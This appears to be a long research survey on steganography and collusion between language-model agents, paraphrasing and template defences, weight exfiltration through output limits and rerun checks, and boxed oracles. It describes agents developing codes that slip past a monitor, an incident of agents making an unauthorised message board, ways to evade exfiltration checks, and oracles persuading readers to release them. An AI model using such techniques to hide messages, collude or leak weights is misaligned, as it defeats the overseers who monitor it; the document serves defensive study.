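Good schemes get close to the limit. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes one in which the number of hidden bits approaches the entropy of the cover text as the text gets longer. Language models suit such schemes because software normally uses random numbers to pick each token from the model's probabilities. An encrypted message also looks random, so it can replace those numbers without changing the text's usual statistics. A receiver with the same model and context can then recover the message from the text.

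A better detector can't fully solve the problem. Rinberg and colleagues cite an older theorem that, if basic cryptography is possible, then for any detector that runs in a practical amount of time, some scheme with close to the maximum capacity will evade it. The scheme itself may be slow.

#### A reply of 500 tokens

A *watermark* is also a hidden signal in text, but it usually serves a simpler purpose, such as showing that a particular company's model wrote the text. Rinberg and colleagues report that even the highest-capacity watermarks carry only about 1 bit for roughly every 128 bits of entropy in the text. Watermark designers want the signal to survive editing and the detector to need only a short key. Steganographic schemes can carry far more because they are designed for text that arrives unchanged.

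| | 1 bit of entropy per token | 0.1 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a 500-token reply | 500 bits | 50 bits |
| Most that steganography can hide | 500 bits (about 62 characters) | 50 bits (about 6 characters) |
| Complete watermark blocks, at 1 bit each | 3 | 0 |
| Replies needed to hide a 128-bit encryption key | 1 | 3 |

Real messages between agents may have room for more hidden data than either column suggests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts the entropy of typical agent communication at several bits per token, which would allow well over 1,000 hidden bits in 500 tokens.

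The entropy limit applies only when the text has to pass as honest writing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry about 8,300 bits if the text is allowed to be gibberish. A design can safely rely on the lower figure of 500 bits only if someone compares the text with what an honest writer would have produced and acts on any difference.

The entropy also depends on what information the warden has. Suppose a user asks an agent to repeat a ten-digit phone number. A monitor that can see the request can tell that the agent had no choice of digits, but without the request, the number looks like 33 bits of free choice.

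### Being able to use the channel

Besides channel capacity, two models need a shared key or convention to collude, the ability to write and read hidden messages, and an incentive to do so. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that a hidden message can be undetectable without a secret key if it already looks like random noise, though the receiver still has to know how to extract it.

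In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) separately tested models' ability to hide and recover secrets by supplying the rule for hiding them. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash an everyday request, a short secret and one of six such rules. Each model wrote 2,400 replies and then tried to recover the secrets from its own text. Gemini recovered 331 of 400 secrets under one of the rules.

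At first, the software that checked Gemini's replies under that rule found no secrets in the expected form. Gemini had followed the rule in ways that the instructions didn't spell out. After the team extended the software, it found such unexpected forms in 28.1% of all Gemini's replies, compared with 1.0% of Claude's and 0.3% of GPT's.

Reading hidden messages was a separate skill from writing them. All three models tried to read the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 of the secrets, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 1. Much of Claude's difficulty was that it didn't know where to look. On another set of 72 texts, it recovered 5 secrets with the original instructions and 57 when the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. With the same explanation, GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30.

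In 168 of the 7,200 replies, the checking software could reconstruct a secret that the model failed to recover. A more skilled receiver might also succeed, so a test in which one model both writes and reads can miss some of the danger.

The same kind of test can also overstate how much the text conveys. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts to change one character of the hidden message. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the edited message 4 times. Perhaps it recognised most of a familiar word and filled in the rest, which wouldn't work for a random encryption key.

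An attacker who can train the sending model can teach it both the skill of hiding messages and the convention for encoding them. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes compromised models that hide secrets of up to 32 bits in their answers. The receiver recovered the secret 87% of the time from one answer and 96% of the time from a majority vote over several. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports on five open-weight models trained to carry 32 secret bits per response. Their average scores on standard benchmarks fell by 0.8% to 6.4%, so a customer who checked only those scores might not notice anything.

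### A code learned from one bit of feedback

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two agents can develop a code without any training or help. In the main experiment, the sender writes updates about a public security report, and the receiver chooses which of four network connections to block. Only the sender knows which connection is malicious, and it has instructions to keep this confidential. However, the pair scores a point whenever the receiver blocks the right one.

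A monitor reads each update alongside the report and blocks anything that appears to reveal the finding or looks like a code. After each round, both agents learn whether the choice was right, and the sender also sees which connection the receiver chose. Neither agent starts with a code, and their weights never change.

Each sender played ten games of 60 rounds, always with GPT-5.6 Sol as the receiver and the monitor. The table gives the results of the final checks. Blocked updates count as wrong answers, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

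| Sender | Updates the monitor let through | Receiver correct | Receiver correct with its history erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

The updates did carry the secret. When the researchers replaced Sol's update with one written for a different finding, the receiver switched to that finding in all 160 decisions tested. But the receiver needed its memory of earlier rounds to interpret the updates, and the monitor saw only one update at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) bases its measure of hidden content on this difference between what a receiver can use and what an auditor can recover.

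Success rates like these can be converted into bits. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, estimate the capacity of a hidden channel as

C = n − f × log2(1/f) − (1 − f) × log2((2^n − 1)/(1 − f)),

where n is the length of the secret in bits and f is how often the receiver recovers it. One of four connections is a 2-bit secret, so with f = 0.988, each of Sol's updates carried about 1.9 bits. The formula assumes that a failed attempt reveals almost nothing, so the true figure may be higher. It can't exceed 2 bits in this experiment, because the sender had only four possible findings to report. The updates themselves may have had room for much more.

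#### How the pair agrees on a code

In a simpler version of the game, the sender picks one of four prepared summaries of the same report instead of writing its own, and the receiver guesses which of four secret values the sender saw. There are 24 ways to match the four summaries to the four values. If the sender sticks to one matching, a receiver that learns only "right" or "wrong" after each guess needs at least five rounds to be sure which matching it is, because four right-or-wrong answers can distinguish only 16 possibilities.

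Pairs of Sol agents reached 95% accuracy after 24 rounds. In a related test, the researchers fixed the sender's matching so that it conflicted with what the receiver would naturally expect. The receiver at first got every value wrong but had corrected itself by round eight.

The designer therefore needs to count the feedback as a channel, even though it contains no direct information about the secret. When Dineen and colleagues cut off the feedback after eight rounds, the pairs finished about 29 percentage points lower than pairs that kept receiving it.

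Memory also matters, but the agents don't need much of it. In the security game, a receiver that saw only its latest eight rounds still identified 95.6% of Sol's findings. To stop a code from forming, a designer would have to erase the receiver's history much more often than every eight rounds, and even this wouldn't always work. In one game with Claude Opus 5 as the sender, the receiver identified 13 of 16 findings without any history, because it could recognise the code unaided.

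The game gave both agents a motive by rewarding them when the secret got through. Ordinary work can also provide one, because two agents with a shared goal often do better if one tells the other something it shouldn't, and they find out whether the job succeeded. Dineen and colleagues also point to a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents working on separate tasks turned shared infrastructure into an unauthorised message board. Those agents had found a reason to communicate even though nobody had made communication part of their tasks.

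### Coordination without a message

Copies of one model may not need to communicate to coordinate. Suppose two copies each audit half of a company's accounts and have no contact with each other. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of fraud, both copies will overlook it, just as if they had agreed to. Limiting the capacity of the channel between them can't prevent this, because that capacity is already zero and the matching behavior comes from their shared training.

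Dineen and colleagues measured a mild form of this. They asked separate copies of Sol to match four values with four messages, some as senders and some as receivers. For one family of messages, senders and receivers tended to choose the same matching. When a sender used that matching, a new receiver identified every value before the pair had exchanged any feedback.

In that test, the agents had agreed in advance only on how to read a message, and the message itself still passed between them. A capacity limit can therefore still restrict what one copy learns from another. With no channel at all, two copies can follow the same policy and react the same way to anything they both see, but neither can learn a fact that only the other knows. If only one copy has seen a customer's password, shared training won't help the other guess it.

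To address shared policies, a designer could use another developer's model for the second audit, although models trained on similar text may share blind spots. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes the Colosseum auditing framework, which looks for statistical links between agents' behaviour over time. Such links don't prove collusion, because two honest auditors who examine similar accounts will often act alike too.

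### Paraphrasing

The usual way to reduce hidden capacity is to have a trusted model rewrite each message. Human censors did the same. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased, which suggests that the original word was a code.

An ideal paraphraser would keep the meaning of a message and replace all of its wording. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) treats writing as two steps, choosing what to say and then choosing how to say it. The paper proves that after ideal paraphrasing, the hidden capacity is at most the entropy of the choice of what to say. If a 500-token reply has 500 bits of entropy and 40 of them come from that choice, ideal paraphrasing removes the other 460.

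The remaining 40 bits are harder to remove. For example, an agent that recommends three of ten restaurants can hide almost 7 bits in its selection, since there are 120 possible selections, and a paraphraser can't remove those bits without changing the advice.

Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information gets through a real paraphraser. They were concerned about *encoded reasoning*, in which a model hides its reasoning steps in text that looks like something else. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to hide one of 18 intermediate results, or about 4.2 bits, in its answer and then use that result to work out which political opinion would please the user. The trained model gave more flattering answers than one that answered directly, although it failed to learn the encoding scheme properly in two of six training runs.

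To test the defence, the researchers built the strongest hiding schemes they could, including some adapted from watermarks, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the answers. Under the best conditions, no scheme got more than 3 bits per kilobyte past the paraphraser on average, and most answers carried less than 2 bits. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to general requests by about 8% but barely affected answers to maths questions.

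At that rate, a 500-token reply, which is about 2 kilobytes of English, could hide about 6 bits instead of up to 500. Paraphrasing is much better at preventing models from passing long secrets than short ones. A 128-bit key would take about 43 kilobytes, or 7,000 words, but a 2-bit secret, such as which of four connections is malicious, would fit in about 110 words.

#### When the agents can adapt

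Unlike the 2023 schemes, the agents in *Despite Instructions* could learn from the paraphraser's rewrites. When Dineen and colleagues paraphrased the final updates of Sol pairs that already had a working code, the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, the hidden information per update fell from about 1.9 bits to 0.14.

They then ran three new games with paraphrasing from the first round. The pairs learned more slowly but reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% by the end, or roughly 0.8 to 1.3 bits per update. Matched pairs without paraphrasing all reached 100%. An evaluation that adds a paraphraser only after the code has formed can therefore make the defence look far stronger than it will be in regular use.

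The choice of paraphraser may explain part of this result. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to notice and preserve the hidden information, and mostly had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite text from GPT-4. Dineen and colleagues used another copy of Sol, so the sender and paraphraser may have treated the same details as worth keeping. Three games are also too few to show how often pairs would succeed.

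The rewrites also sometimes altered facts. One changed a statement that logs were available into a statement that someone was actively reviewing them. The team judged that only 28 of 160 rewrites both started from an original that stuck to the report and preserved that original's facts. A company that relied on this defence might send its partners false information.

### Other ways to leave less room

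When a fixed format limits a model to a set of permitted messages, the model can hide information only in which message it chooses. The game with four prepared summaries allowed 2 bits per message, and the Sol pairs learned to use nearly all of it, even though none of the summaries mentioned the secret. When Dineen and colleagues replaced the sender's updates in the security game with one standard reply for every finding, the receiver's accuracy dropped to about 27%, close to chance. So if an update only needs to report public facts, ordinary software can fill in a single template, and the agent that knows the secret doesn't need to write anything.

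Another option is to make text generation more predictable. Lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are, makes it favor the most likely tokens, which reduces the entropy of text with no hidden message. Checking outputs against a rerun with the same random numbers is stricter, because someone who has tampered with the server can then change very few tokens without being detected. But neither method helps if the model itself is hiding something. A model can choose different words for different secrets even at a temperature of zero, and an exact rerun will reproduce the same hidden message.

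If an attacker has trained models to hide messages, a developer can try to remove the behaviour or detect it inside the model. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* reports that about 1,500 steps of further training largely removed it. Paraphrasing the text also disrupted the messages, because the receiver relied on exact tokens. The paper predicts that attackers could make the code survive rewording by adding redundancy, which would leave less capacity for the message itself. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, probes that read the models' internal activity distinguished all five altered models from their unmodified versions. Such probes require access to the model's internals and a clean copy for comparison, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

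None of these limits on text affects reasoning that a model never writes down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

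## Can limits on outgoing data keep model weights from being stolen?

A 128-bit encryption key fits in one short reply, so only a very tight limit on outgoing data can protect it. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are far larger. For a leading model, they take up a terabyte (TB) or more, at least 8 trillion bits, while a typical answer takes up a few kilobytes. A company might therefore be able to limit outgoing data enough to prevent theft of the weights and still send its customers all the answers they want.

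### A cap on everything that leaves

Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Companies run their models on inference servers, which need the weights to generate answers. Greenblatt considers the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls those servers. If the only cable out of the building can carry 10 gigabytes (GB) a day, stealing 1,000 GB of weights takes at least 100 days, whatever software the attacker runs.

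A cap is also simple enough to check thoroughly. Greenblatt suggests splitting the fibre-optic cable so that several independent devices can count the outgoing data. The building would have one entrance, thick concrete walls and shielding against radio signals, and guards would search people on their way out.

The cap can't be lower than the amount of data customers need, so the argument depends on how much a model writes over its lifetime. Greenblatt started from Chinchilla scaling, a rule for spending a training budget efficiently, which calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. If a company expected its best model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training, it would usually do better to train a stronger model. He therefore expected use to exceed training by a factor of 10 to 100 at most, and perhaps to fall well short of it. Much of that use is reading prompts, which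 don't have to be sent out. He concluded that a top model's total output would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and might be about the same size.

The ratio is worse for small, cheap models, which companies build to generate enormous amounts of text.

Greenblatt illustrated the scale with a hypothetical future model whose weights take up 100 TB. Suppose it writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. The total size depends on how well the company can compress the text:

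| Data sent per token | All 8 billion books | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes (roughly, uncompressed) | 1,600 TB | 16 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | The same size |
| 0.1 bits | 10 TB | One tenth |

He used the figure of 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic. To approach it, the company would run a weaker model, one whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected building. Both copies predict each token of the answer, so the strong model only has to send corrections. With *arithmetic coding*, a token to which the weak model gave probability p takes about log2(1/p) bits to send. That is about 0.014 bits for a probability of 99% and 10 bits for one in a thousand. In early tests with small models, the answers took less than 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more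 predictably.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that it would be a useful defence even if it couldn't guarantee that.

#### A cap mostly buys time

More recent estimates make a strict lifetime cap look difficult. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI outputs roughly 1 TB of text a day, which is also roughly the size of a frontier model. An attacker who controlled all of that output could therefore steal the weights in about a day. A year's output is about 365 times the size of the model, although it comes from several models.

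Compressing outgoing data would allow a lower cap. In tests, arithmetic coding with an ordinary language model reduced real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, and small add-ons trained on particular topics reduced them to 9%. At 9%, the minimum time for a theft would rise from one day to about ten.

A more extreme method has a weak model draft an answer and then ask a strong model ten yes/no questions about it. The strong model's replies take ten bits in total, whereas a full answer to a competition maths problem takes about 18,000. With Claude Haiku asking and Claude Opus answering, the method closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. That is too unreliable for a company to rely on when setting its cap on outgoing data.

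As a reader of the post pointed out, someone would notice if every request failed for 24 hours, so a careful thief can use only part of the traffic. The cap is for cases where nobody notices or the staff react too slowly. It needs some slack for busy periods, which software can provide by allowing short bursts while enforcing a daily total. It also has to apply to the combined output of all the servers, because 10,000 servers could each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights.

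### Checking answers by rerunning them

A thief who wants to stay hidden has to keep the model's answers readable, and so must encode the weights in the choice of words. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability. This catches long strings of numbers but can miss ordinary-looking text that contains a hidden message.

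Rinberg and colleagues use a stricter test. An AI company can rerun its own model to find out, rather than guess, what the output would have been if no one had hidden data in it.

This is possible because the software that picks each token calculates its random numbers from a starting value, the *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. Suppose the model gives "Friday" a probability of 60% and "Monday" 40%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "Friday" if it is below 0.6. If the seed gives 0.35, an uncompromised server will pick "Friday". To send "Monday" as part of a hidden message, a compromised server has to output a different token from the one the seed determines.

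The check works as follows:

1. A trusted system records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the recorded answers at random, so the attacker can't predict which ones it will check.
3. It runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position. This is several times cheaper than generating the answer again.
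4. It recreates the random numbers from the seed and checks whether an honest server could have picked each token.

In step 3, the model reads the answer that the customer received, so a mismatch at one position doesn't cause mismatches at later positions. The company can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

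#### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order often depends on how many other requests a chip is handling at the time. The probability of "Friday" might come out as 60.0% on one run and 59.9% on the next. This makes no difference if the random number is 0.35, but if it is 0.5995, the first run produces "Friday" and the second produces "Monday". When the random number is this close to the cutoff, an attacker can choose either word and blame rounding.

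Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini for 1,000 answers to one prompt, using the same seed each time. At about 95% of the points the answers reached, they all continued with the same token. For Llama-3.1-8B, which the team ran on its own system, the figure was 99.8%.

#### Turning the remaining freedom into bits

The verification server gives each token a score, which estimates how likely an honest server would be to pick it with that seed, allowing for rounding. Let A_t be the set of tokens at position t that score above a chosen threshold. An attacker who uses only acceptable tokens can send at most

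log2 |A_1| + log2 |A_2| + … + log2 |A_n| bits

in an answer of n tokens. A position with one acceptable token adds nothing, because log2 1 = 0. If 2% of the positions in a 500-token answer have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the answer can carry 10 hidden bits. Without the check, it could carry 500 bits at 1 bit of entropy per token.

In tests of a 30-billion-parameter model, about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens got the worst possible score, so the team added a second check based on how highly the model ranked the token. A low-scoring token among the model's top eight choices counts as "suspicious" and can carry at most log2 8 = 3 bits. One outside the top eight counts as "dangerous".

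They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most that an attacker could send was less than 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry, a slowdown of at least 200 times. For 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of daily traffic,

without the check: 1 TB ÷ 1 TB per day = 1 day

with the check: 1 TB ÷ (0.005 × 1 TB per day) = 200 days.

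The one-day figure assumes that the thief fills every answer with data, which would turn the answers into gibberish. At 2 bytes per token, a thief who hides 1 bit in each token of readable text needs 16 days even without the check. The check therefore slows that thief by a factor of about 12 rather than 200.

A delay of this length still gives staff months to find the intrusion. If a theft takes years, newer models may be better than the stolen one by the time the thief has all of it.

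The bound holds only if the verification server is honest, the records are complete, no data leaves through a side channel such as timing, and the attacker does not control the seeds. If the attacker did control the seeds, a compromised server could try many of them until one gave an answer with the right hidden message, and that answer would pass the check perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that an attacker might find prompts that produce unusually many near-ties.

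### False alarms and patient thieves

The paper gives two false-positive rates for the 30-billion-parameter result. The abstract puts the rate below 10^-2, which is 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10^-2 %, which is 0.01%. The paper's graphs show false positives in percent, so the abstract may be missing a percent sign.

The false-alarm rate applies to each token, so in answers of 500 tokens, 1% means five false alarms per answer and 0.01% means one in every 20 answers. Even at the lower rate, a company would get far too many alarms to investigate them all. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the results from many tokens.

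Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. In simulated series of 250 answers from four models, the rule raised an alarm in 98–100% of the honest series. It also missed every attack by a server without access to the seed, because those attacks hid data in tokens the model ranked highly, which the rule never counts as dangerous.

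Their own method looks at whole answers. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that differed from the rerun, so a mismatch alone means little. A mismatch is more suspicious if the choice between the two tokens wasn't close. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. It multiplies the score by a number above 1 when such mismatches occur more often than in honest traffic, and by a number below 1 when they don't. It sets these numbers so that honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then gives

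P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α,

however long the monitor runs. The team set the alarm at 200, so α is 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest traffic, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the prompts and the servers stay similar to those in the calibration data.

This monitor detected every attack by a server that couldn't see the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A server that knows the seed is harder to catch because it can confine the hidden data to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers, because honest reruns of that model differ more often even when the choice isn't close.

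If a thief could keep up that undetected rate across 1 TB of text a day, stealing 1 TB of weights would take about 530 days. Stealing a 128-bit encryption key would take only about 4,200 tokens, which fit in nine 500-token answers.

### Shrinking the weights before stealing them

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but a thief can compress further because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until it has been repaired. Assuming such repair, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika, 2024) reports up to 16-fold compression with little loss of quality.

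A longer paper, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), explains the method. The thief divides the weights into small groups and builds a codebook of typical groups. For each group, the thief stores only the number of the closest entry, then encodes the remaining errors in the same way. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and trains the model a little more to repair the damage from compression.

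Compression reduced the small model Qwen2-1.5B from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which is about 14-fold, although the paper reports it as 16-fold. After repair training, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model that started from random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, about what guessing would achieve, so the compressed file did contain the model's knowledge.

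Results for larger models are less clear. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per weight, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training. The paper suggests that 100-fold compression or more may be possible, based on how closely the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B match the originals, but the team didn't run full evaluations of that model.

Combining 16-fold compression with the verification result would cut the 200 days to 12.5. This calculation draws on two separate studies of different models, and nobody has demonstrated such a theft. If the 1 TB file were already compressed to 4 bits per weight, shrinking the weights to about 1 bit would make the theft only four times faster, taking about 50 days.

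Brown and colleagues estimate the duration of a theft in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of 10%. With 32-fold compression, which they call extreme, the formula gives:

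| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief limited to text succeeds 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. The table shows that sending one image a day helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. A company can reduce this risk by generating images and speech on separate servers, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

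The team also tested three ways to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress increased the resources needed for compression by only 3–10%. Regularly transforming the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, failed for a single layer because an attacker could easily undo the change. Recovering a whole model looked much harder. The measure that needed the fewest resources was a hidden mark in the weights recording when and where the company had stored that copy, which can help trace a theft but can't prevent one. The mark survived further training, though the team didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

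### What developers have adopted

When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 security measures, which also included a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic did not publish the limits, but it expected them eventually to become low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. To set up the controls, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect intrusions. In 2026, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues described these limits as already in use.

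The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work involves security engineers from AI companies, wants stronger limits. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024. A system at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for reaching this level, with a target date of 2028 or 2029.

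Under the standard, hardware limits the flow of data out of the areas that hold the weights, so the limit applies even if attackers control all the software and go undetected. Each organisation sets its own limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The guidance explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls if it isn't. The standard also forbids connections to outside networks, so a company couldn't serve a public chatbot directly from a network that meets the standard. This makes the size assumption much easier to meet, since a research team needs far less output than millions of customers.

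### When a small amount of data is worth as much as the weights

A limit on outgoing data that protects the weights may not protect the key to an encrypted copy of them. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly protected storage system and then needs only the key from the main servers. The key is 32 bytes, so a cap of 1 GB a day won't stop the attacker from sending it out. The company has to protect its backups as carefully as its inference servers and keep the key away from both.

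Customised models are another example. A company might run a public model with a private add-on trained on its own data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues put such add-ons at 10 to 200 megabytes. With 1 GB of outgoing data a day, a thief could take a 100-megabyte add-on in 2.4 hours.

An attacker may not need to steal the weights to misuse the model. Greenblatt notes that someone who controls the servers could run the model there without any monitoring. He thinks this is probably much less serious than weight theft but could still cause huge problems.

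In *distillation*, an outsider asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, without taking the weights. A billion tokens of answers take up about 2 GB, or 0.2% of the 1 TB that a large provider might send out in a day. Recomputing the answers to check them wouldn't reveal the theft, because an uncompromised server produced every token.

Brown and colleagues report that models trained only on another model's answers typically perform significantly worse than that model. But Rinberg and colleagues warn that someone with large-scale access can gradually reproduce most of a model's behaviour and reduce its commercial value. A thief who controls the servers could also distil the model into a smaller one on site and steal that instead. Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to hide, because it would occupy many chips for a long time.

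Rinberg and colleagues treat distillation as a separate problem with its own defences, such as limiting how much each customer can ask and hiding or blurring the probabilities behind each token. Hiding them can greatly increase the resources needed to copy a model, as it did in the French-answering experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. Limits per customer help less against a thief with many accounts. With the 200,000 accounts that Brown and colleagues assume, a thief could collect a billion tokens by requesting only 5,000 through each.

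## Should a very capable AI be restricted to answers of a few bits?

A cap on outgoing data can protect a model's weights while people still read everything the model writes. But if the model is the untrusted component and is much better at persuasion than its readers, its answers could be dangerous too. It might talk someone into giving it more freedom. A tester also can't reset a human reader and try every message on them, as they could with a planner.

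An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control one and found that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges". *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) reduces the problem to a simple model in which the oracle always picks the answer that earns it the highest reward. In this model, at least one possible answer would lead readers to release the oracle, and release brings the maximum reward, so the oracle gives that answer.

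Nobody knows whether such an answer exists for any real AI. Armstrong and O'Rorke assume the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. They also mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and often persuaded another to release it.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that people have checked beforehand. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no. An answer that would lead to the oracle's release isn't on the list, so the oracle can't give it, whatever its motives. If people can't list the answers in advance, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. This safeguard is weaker because the estimate could easily be wrong.

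Suppose the list contains 32 companies, so an answer carries 5 bits, and the question is whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the length of the list and r is the rank that the chosen company actually achieves. First place earns 1, ninth place about 0.74 and last place 0.

The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are safe individually but together lead to its release. Two oracles can also produce such a combination. If people consider messages of up to 5 bits safe, they might ask one oracle for the first half of a 10-bit answer and another for the second half. They have vetted all 32 possible 5-bit messages, but two of these can combine into any of 1,024 longer ones. Splitting the answer is safe if people can check and reward the first half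 before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can gain by supplying half of a dangerous message.

### Answers that make themselves true

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't stop it from choosing an answer for its effects. Suppose it is rewarded for correctly naming which of two companies' shares will rise more next week. If it said nothing, company A's shares would rise 5% and company B's 3%, but investors' purchases add 4 percentage points to whichever company it names. If it names B, B rises 7% and beats A. Naming A would also earn the full reward, so the oracle can decide which company benefits. If the purchases added only 1 point, only naming A would earn the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking low-bandwidth oracles only questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

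Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes the reward for influencing readers:

1. The oracle answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's profit. Nobody reads the answer yet.
2. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
3. Occasionally, a random *erasure* hides the answer from everyone for good. An automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

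If F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, one suitable reward is

R = −I_E × (F − o)².

The oracle gets the highest average reward by giving the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. Persuading readers to release the oracle would not increase its reward, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions, but not for the ones people read.

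In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read it is no longer in the situation it assumes. For example, an investor wants to know what a company will earn now that the prediction is public. The only prediction that stays correct once published is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

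For warnings, though, the counterfactual answer is often the useful one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. For example, a factory owner needs to know how likely a fire is if nobody acts to prevent it.

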